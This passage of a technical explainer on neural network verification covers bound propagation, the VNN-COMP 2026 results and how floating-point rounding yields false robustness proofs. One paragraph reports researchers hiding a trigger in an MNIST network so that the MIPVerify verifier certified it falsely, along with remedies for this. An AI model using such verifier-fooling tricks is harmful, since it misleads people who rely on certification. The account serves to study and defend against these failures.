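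On larger networks, bound propagation usually gives a looser bound than a linear program that uses the same neuron bounds. The LP relaxation keeps both lower limits on a ReLU, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, so the tighter one applies at each point. Bound propagation must use a single lower line, y ≥ αz. Any α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best α depends on the rest of the network.

Suppose the margin is

ReLU(z) − ½z + 0.1,

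where z is a weighted sum of pixels that ranges from −1 to 1. The true minimum is 0.1, at z = 0. Replacing the ReLU with αz gives (α − ½)z + 0.1, which can fall as low as 0.1 − |α − ½|.

| Slope α | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.4 |

The best slope proves robustness here without branching, but a poor one leaves the question undecided. α,β-CROWN starts with a guess for each slope and improves the guesses by gradient ascent. It computes how the bound would change with each slope, moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any step.

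### How the multipliers handle a split

Branching creates another difficulty because plain bound propagation doesn't use the constraint that each split adds. Suppose the verifier had kept α at 0 in this example and split on the ReLU. In the "on" case, z is at least 0, so the margin, ½z + 0.1, is at least 0.1. But plain bound propagation uses only the pixel ranges, which still allow z to fall to −1, so it returns a lower bound of −0.4 again.

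Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by giving each split a multiplier β that is zero or positive. In the "on" case, the verifier subtracts βz from the margin. Since z can't be negative in this case, the subtraction never raises the margin, and the minimum of

½z + 0.1 − βz

over the whole box is a valid lower bound. With β = ½, the z terms cancel and the bound is 0.1. In the "off" case, z can't be positive, so the verifier adds βz instead and again gets 0.1. It tunes the multipliers by gradient ascent along with the slopes.

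Bounding each node takes the same matrix multiplications with different numbers, so a GPU can bound a large batch of nodes at once. Linear programs are harder to batch because the steps an LP solver takes depend on the particular program.

### Why faster bounds usually win

If looser bounds force a verifier to split k more times along every branch, the search tree can become 2^k times as large. A verifier that bounds nodes 1,000 times as fast can search about ten extra levels of splitting in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024.

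Wang and colleagues reported in 2021 that their verifier was up to 1,000 times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs, and that it timed out less often than existing methods. They also found that it generally gets tighter bounds than a typical verifier based on linear programs if it also tunes the slopes used to bound neurons in earlier layers.

Bound propagation has a bigger advantage on large networks, because MIPVerify's linear programs grow with the network and bound one neuron at a time, while bound propagation can bound a whole layer in one backward pass.

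Faster bounding can't make up for bounds that are much too loose, because 20 extra levels of branching could multiply the number of subproblems by a million. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) argues that fast, imprecise bounds become less effective on larger and harder networks. Its verifier greatly reduces the number of subproblems by using constraints that cover several ReLUs together, and it solves the remaining ones on a GPU. The paper reports certification gains of up to 28% on networks that were considerably more accurate than those in earlier work.

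α,β-CROWN has also added tighter bounds over time. It now uses cutting planes, and in 2025 it gained Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a subproblem that can't contain an adversarial example. In one control application, this cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half, according to the developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

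### Where integer programs survive

α,β-CROWN still uses MIPVerify's approach on smaller networks. Bound propagation with tuned slopes computes the neuron bounds, and a solver then handles the MILP. This replaces the linear programs that MIPVerify runs for individual neurons, which took up most of its time on networks that were easy to verify.

Two other current tools combine the methods differently. Bright, from the University of Kent, runs branch and bound on a GPU and can pass subproblems to a MILP solver under certain conditions. This is most likely to help deep in the search tree, where few ReLUs are undecided. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, combines MILP solving and its own GPU search with bound propagation and two other ways of enclosing a network's possible outputs.

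*FocusBranch*, from November 2026, uses MILPs to verify robustness to attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. It starts with large families of pixel sets, such as all the sets that include at least two pixels from a chosen group, and tries to prove a whole family safe by bound propagation. If that fails, it divides the family and tries again. If a family contains only one set and the bound is still inconclusive, it uses MIPVerify's encoding to write a MILP in which only the pixels in that set can vary. It called the MILP solver for only 206 of the 2,799 queries it verified.

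*FocusBranch* also directly compares its method with MIPVerify's encoding on the same networks, though not with the MIPVerify program itself. The MIPVerify-style method put the whole problem, including the choice of pixels, into one MILP and gave it to Gurobi. The table combines the results for changes to three, four, five and six pixels.

| Method (measurements of 2026) | Verified, fully connected networks | Mean time on those | Verified, convolutional networks |
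|---|---|---|---|
| One MILP | 1,245 | 58.7 s | 0 |
| FocusBranch | 1,599 | 44.6 s | 1,200 |

The single MILP verified 78% as many queries as FocusBranch on the fully connected networks, which have 384 to 1,536 neurons, and none on the convolutional networks, which have at least 3,604 neurons. Each method's mean time covers only the queries it verified, so the means are not for the same set of queries.

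For the small leftover problems, however, the MILP solver was faster. Replacing Gurobi with α,β-CROWN made this step take ten times as long on average in a test on the 384-neuron network with three changed pixels. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Start-up time may have contributed, since α,β-CROWN had 5.6 seconds of overhead even on trivial networks in the 2026 competition.

This comparison covers sparse changes, so we can't use it to determine how much faster α,β-CROWN is than MIPVerify on an l-infinity box. We can't use Wang and colleagues' factor of 1,000 either, because it applies to LP-based branch and bound in general, while a commercial MILP solver adds its own cuts and other techniques.

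### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and each team could choose a machine with a GPU or one with more processor cores. The top eight tools all ran on GPU machines.

A correct proof or adversarial example earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. Speed makes no difference within the time limit. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so a benchmark with 18 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries, covering image classifiers as well as applications such as aircraft control and power grids.

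| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026, out of 2,400 | Queries settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1055.5 | 1,776 |
| Bright | – | 7 | 1000.5 | 2,048 |

MIPVerify did not enter in either year.

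Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. Vibecheck settled only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018.

PyRAT, a closed-source tool from the French research institute CEA List, encloses the network's possible outputs in zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of ReLU states leads to a contradiction, it records a rule that excludes the combination elsewhere in the search. NeuralSAT would have come third without its penalties for wrong answers.

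Verification has become much faster since Reluplex. Ladner and colleagues note that the original collision-avoidance queries took from seconds to days to verify, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 of these queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

Many of the competition's queries can be settled without a complete verifier. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs a PGD attack and then bound propagation with tuned slopes. It never branches, yet it settled 1,551 queries, or 46% of the total.

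### Results on image classifiers

The table shows the top four tools' results on four sets of image classifiers. Each entry gives the number of queries settled, with the number of robustness proofs in brackets. For the other settled queries, the tools found adversarial examples.

| Networks (measurements of 2026) | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual | 200 | 160 (127) | 158 (125) | 137 (104) | 119 (88) |
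| TinyImageNet, residual | 200 | 177 (139) | 178 (139) | 136 (100) | 110 (75) |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 (18) | 16 (16) | 15 (15) | 15 (15) |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 (123) | 111 (111) | 63 (63) | 70 (70) |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks sort small colour photographs into 100 and 200 classes. Each has 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and at least 17 convolutional layers. The time limit was 100 seconds per query.

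These figures cover a filtered set of images. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, first removed every image that plain CROWN, without tuned slopes or branching, could prove robust. The tools would presumably have settled a larger share of a normal, unfiltered test set. The team kept some images with known adversarial examples, and these make up about 18% of the CIFAR-100 queries.

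The tools differ mainly in how many images they prove robust. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple's PGD attack found 33 adversarial examples, as many as α,β-CROWN found, but SuperSimple proved no images robust, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Most of those proofs therefore probably required branching, although SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and may have run out of time.

VGG-16 is by far the largest of these networks, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values per picture. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 queries, but they range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel, so some cover far smaller sets of pictures than a full l-infinity box. The time limit was also much longer, averaging 20 minutes per query.

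Vision transformers are harder to verify because they contain smooth functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. MIPVerify's encoding is exact only for piecewise linear functions, but bound propagation can also handle smooth curves by placing straight lines above and below them. To verify these networks, α,β-CROWN splits the range of a curve's input into smaller pieces, where the lines fit more closely.

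The two transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 are 60% and 62%. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, a usual transformer operation, with a simpler one. Epsilon was only 1/255, or one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unsettled after 100 seconds each.

The α,β-CROWN team filtered these queries by removing images that a method like plain CROWN could easily prove robust and images for which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts.

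ACT, a tool outside the top four, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. Almost no image with a known adversarial example remained in the set, so the competition had little chance of catching a false proof, and this result should be treated with caution. It also lowered every other tool's rescaled score on this benchmark. Without it, α,β-CROWN's total would have been about 2,383 and Vibecheck's about 2,313, but the top four would have ranked in the same order.

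Two other image benchmarks show how much the results depend on the property being checked. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 queries about slight camera movements in a room, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. It also proved 66 of 72 queries on a cut-down object detector, which only required the detector to keep at least one box that correctly identified the object.

The best tools can still fail to settle queries on small networks. One benchmark used fully connected networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained on three image datasets, and allowed an average of 30 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each left 28 of the 180 queries unsettled, although both proved most or all of the queries on VGG-16, a much larger network.

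### 60,000 queries on certifiably trained networks

*Certified training* minimises an upper bound on a network's worst loss anywhere in the box, usually one computed with interval arithmetic. The resulting networks are easier to prove robust but usually less accurate on unchanged pictures.

Ladner and colleagues tested six such networks, all convolutional with seven layers. The networks were trained with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the interval bound and the loss on adversarial examples from PGD. The researchers used α,β-CROWN to try to verify each network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

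| Network and epsilon (measurements of 2026) | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Adversarial accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
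| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the proofs, since any image that timed out might be robust.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. These used about 832 hours of computing, or almost five weeks on one machine. Nearly half of that time went to the wide CIFAR-10 network at epsilon 2/255.

Because of the timeouts, the results also don't show which network is most robust. At 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for almost six percentage points more of the images on the standard network than on the wide one. But the wide network's true adversarial accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may well be more robust. The ranges for the other two pairs of networks also overlap.

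The results are still far better than MIPVerify's from 2018. Both CIFAR-10 networks at epsilon 8/255 are more accurate, and are proved robust on a larger share of test images, than Xiao and colleagues' network, which reached 40.45% and 20.27%. Training and verification both changed in between, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the verifier.

Progress at an epsilon of 8/255 seems to have slowed, though. Kaulen and colleagues tuned older and newer certified training methods equally carefully and found only modest differences between them at this epsilon. They also found that researchers often tune their training settings on the test set, which inflates published accuracies.

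The organisers chose 60 of the 60,000 queries for a competition benchmark, including 18 that had timed out. With an average limit of six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

A long time limit may not be necessary to compare training methods. Kaulen and colleagues cut α,β-CROWN's limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and still identified the same networks as the best trade-offs between accuracy and proven robustness. At epsilon 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for networks trained with MTL-IBP, and from 1,585 to 227 hours for those trained with SABR, a related method. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to get the same result.

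## Can an "exact" answer be wrong?

An "exact" answer can be wrong because the proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The solver rounds during its search, and the network rounds when it classifies an image. A complete verifier's answer is exact for the network as a mathematical function, but a deployed network computes a slightly different function.

### Rounding and the order of addition

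Neural networks often compute in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Just above 16,777,216 (2^24), it can represent only every second whole number. Suppose a network computes a margin as

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5.

The true value is 0.5. Working from left to right, the computer rounds the first sum back to 16,777,216, so the 1 disappears and the result is −0.5. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, it gets 0.5.

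Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, but an addition with a result near 1 can still be off by about 0.00000006, and computing one score may take thousands of additions. The order of these additions depends on the hardware and software. *TAO* (2025) attributes differences between runs to this order, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling.

If rounding changes the margin by at most E, it can change the margin's sign only when the exact margin is between −E and E. In the two-pixel network, the smallest margin is 0.25 − 2ε. When ε is 0.1, this is 0.05, which is far too large for rounding to change its sign. When ε is 0.1249999, it is 0.0000002, and rounding could change the sign and therefore the answer.

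### Solver tolerances

MILP solvers also accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints. By default, Gurobi allows an error of 0.000001 in a linear constraint and 0.00001 in a whole-number variable. In MIPVerify's encoding, the constraint y ≤ u·a keeps an "off" ReLU's output at 0 only if a is exactly 0. If a is 0.00001 and u is 100, the output can reach 0.001. Tighter bounds reduce this error by lowering u.

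The solver's tolerances allow solutions that the network can't produce, so on their own they mainly risk false adversarial examples. Rounding inside the solver can also remove real solutions, and the solver may then report a false proof of robustness. This error is more serious because a false proof gives the user no image to check.

### Wrong answers from MIPVerify

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found false proofs on networks trained in a normal way. They used one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, both with Xiao and colleagues' small convolutional design and training method. For each network, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then searched the box around each darkened image for an adversarial example, using five ways of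 computing convolutions in PyTorch.

| Convolution method (measurements of 2020) | MNIST, false proofs out of 32 | CIFAR-10, false proofs out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

They found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of them.

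The search started from a picture that MIPVerify had identified as close to misclassification. It succeeded in all 35 cases where the network's computed margin at this picture was below 0.00000083. In 18 of these cases, the network already misclassified the starting picture.

The incomplete verifier CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds happened to provide a safety margin. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN give a false proof when they designed the network themselves.

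In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) produced a much larger error by altering a network. They added a hidden trigger to Kolter and Wong's 4,804-ReLU MNIST network so that every test image had an adversarial example within epsilon 0.1. The true adversarial error was 100%, but MIPVerify with Gurobi reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

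The cause was the same kind of rounding as in the sum above. The solver works in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, but it can still lose a small number when adding it to a huge one. MIPVerify also gave false proofs with two other solvers, CPLEX and GLPK, on simpler networks with the same weakness.

More careful arithmetic in the verifier would prevent that error, but a correct bound on the exact scores doesn't bound the scores that a deployed network computes. In 2025, researchers built networks that switch labels only in a particular deployment environment, and argued that every sound verifier they knew of gives wrong answers about such networks.

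### How often are ordinary networks affected?

Indirect evidence suggests that rounding rarely changes the result for an ordinary network and an ordinary test image. Zombori and colleagues took Kolter and Wong's original network, changed every weight at random by up to a millionth of its value, and verified it again. The result was the same for every test image. With changes of up to a thousandth, the adversarial error fell only from 4.38% to 4.37%.

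A millionth is more than the error from rounding one weight to single precision, so few if any of these images were close enough to the border for tiny errors to matter. But this was only one network, and random changes to the weights don't reproduce every effect of rounding.

Jia and Rinard chose their images to be borderline, so their rate of 82 in 320 doesn't apply to a normal test set. The rate is more relevant to critical radii, because the search for one also ends at the border between robust and non-robust. A radius of 0.046 is probably correct to three decimal places, but a seventh decimal place would mean little.

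Errors sometimes occur without anyone looking for them. Jia and Rinard cite earlier large benchmarks on which Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave incorrect results. They also cite a study of networks with weights or neurons removed, in which MIPVerify returned "not a number".

### What do the remedies cost?

The check that needs the least computation is to run each reported adversarial example through the deployed network, which takes one classification per example. This detects false adversarial examples but not false proofs of robustness.

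A user can guard against small errors in proofs by requiring a safety margin, such as subtracting 0.001 from the correct label's score before verification. In the two-pixel network, this lowers the largest provable epsilon only from 0.125 to 0.1245. Jia and Rinard warn that such a margin guarantees nothing, because the true error may be larger. Someone who designs a network to deceive the verifier can also rescale its scores to make any fixed margin too small.

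Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by about a billionth before verification. This left the accuracy of ordinary networks unchanged. In the network with the hidden trigger, it disabled the trigger about half the time. In a test where the trigger still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem on 98.3% of test images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks would need other defences.

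A more systematic approach is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that its own rounding can't produce a false proof. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes GPUPoly, an incomplete verifier that does this and also widens each sum to cover every order of addition. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the arithmetic operations. It also prevents GPUPoly from using standard linear algebra libraries.

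Even then, the guarantee depends on how the deployed network computes. Jia and Rinard point out that Winograd convolutions or lower-precision hardware would invalidate such a proof unless the verifier modelled them too. Fixing the order of operations would remove one source of variation, but *TAO* notes that making software reproducible noticeably slows it down and adds noticeable engineering work.

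A MILP solver could use exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. Jia and Rinard expected this to be too slow, and the neuron bounds would have to be computed exactly as well. The proof would also apply only to a network run with exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of supported.

Quantised networks can avoid this problem. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error, so every deployment gives the same answer. But the user has to train and deploy a quantised network, and can't apply the proof to an existing network with ordinary weights.

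### How the 2026 competition checked answers

Earlier verification competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints slightly, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. One tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside the permitted box.

Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which the submitted picture must lie exactly within the box. The organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the picture counts as a valid counterexample and overrides any other tool's claim of a proof.

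If the output misses a condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise another tool. For example, if the correct label still leads by 0.00005 in the reference run, the picture isn't an adversarial example there, though it might be one on the tool's own hardware. The organisers acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so the rule makes borderline decisions reproducible, but they still depend on the software.

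Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track.

| Tool (measurements of 2026) | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | text classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | text classifiers |
| nnenum | 58 | text classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | images with realistic distortions |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
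| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The counts include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but didn't supply a valid one, so not all of them are false proofs. Such cases may make up much of the total for Agate, an early prototype that supplied no valid counterexamples. The text classifiers have only 128 hidden ReLUs, so even very small networks can expose errors.

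The counts may also miss some false proofs. Unless the organisers know the true answer, they can detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 2023 competition. Marabou reported proofs for every query on a vision transformer benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample. The proofs were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. ACT's 200 unconfirmed proofs in 2026 were on the same benchmark.

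SoundnessBench avoids this problem with networks whose adversarial examples are known in advance but hard for attacks to find. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 hidden adversarial examples, and discarded any that a stronger attack could find. They also included ordinary queries so that developers couldn't assume every answer was "not robust". The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

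Kaulen and colleagues reported that every query in the 2025 competition's version of the benchmark had a counterexample. Any claimed proof therefore probably came from a bug. The 2026 version had 60 queries, and five tools each proved 14 of them robust. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, settled 59 and got the other one wrong. Vibecheck settled 53 without an error, while NeuralSAT settled 27 and got eight wrong. SuperSimple's PGD attack found none of the hidden examples.

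### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also output its proof for a much simpler program to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are usually too complex to be proved correct, so proving the checker correct is easier.

Marabou can produce such proofs. Each one contains the search tree and, for every discarded case, a set of multipliers that turn the constraints into a contradiction. Take the case in the two-pixel network where the first ReLU is off. An adversarial example would need y₂ ≥ 0.25, but the constraints also include

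y₂ ≤ ½x₁ + ½x₂ − 0.4, x₁ ≤ 0.6 and x₂ ≤ 0.6.

Adding the first two inequalities and half of each pixel limit gives 0.25 ≤ 0.2, which is false. The checker needs only the multipliers 1, 1, ½ and ½ to confirm this. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a checker based on this lemma as the first certified checker for neural network verification.

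These proofs can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing facts that a proof doesn't need. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

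*PICID* (2025) found that, for queries without a counterexample, writing proofs in a format that an external checker can read took 1.18 to 1.6 times as long on average as producing Marabou's own kind of proof. The checker rejected two proofs from PICID, a new verifier built on Marabou. In another case, PICID wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, and the checker flagged steps in the proof that it couldn't confirm.

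A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier's search, but it still applies only to the network in exact arithmetic unless the constraints also model the deployed network's rounding. Ladner and colleagues list requiring checked proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.
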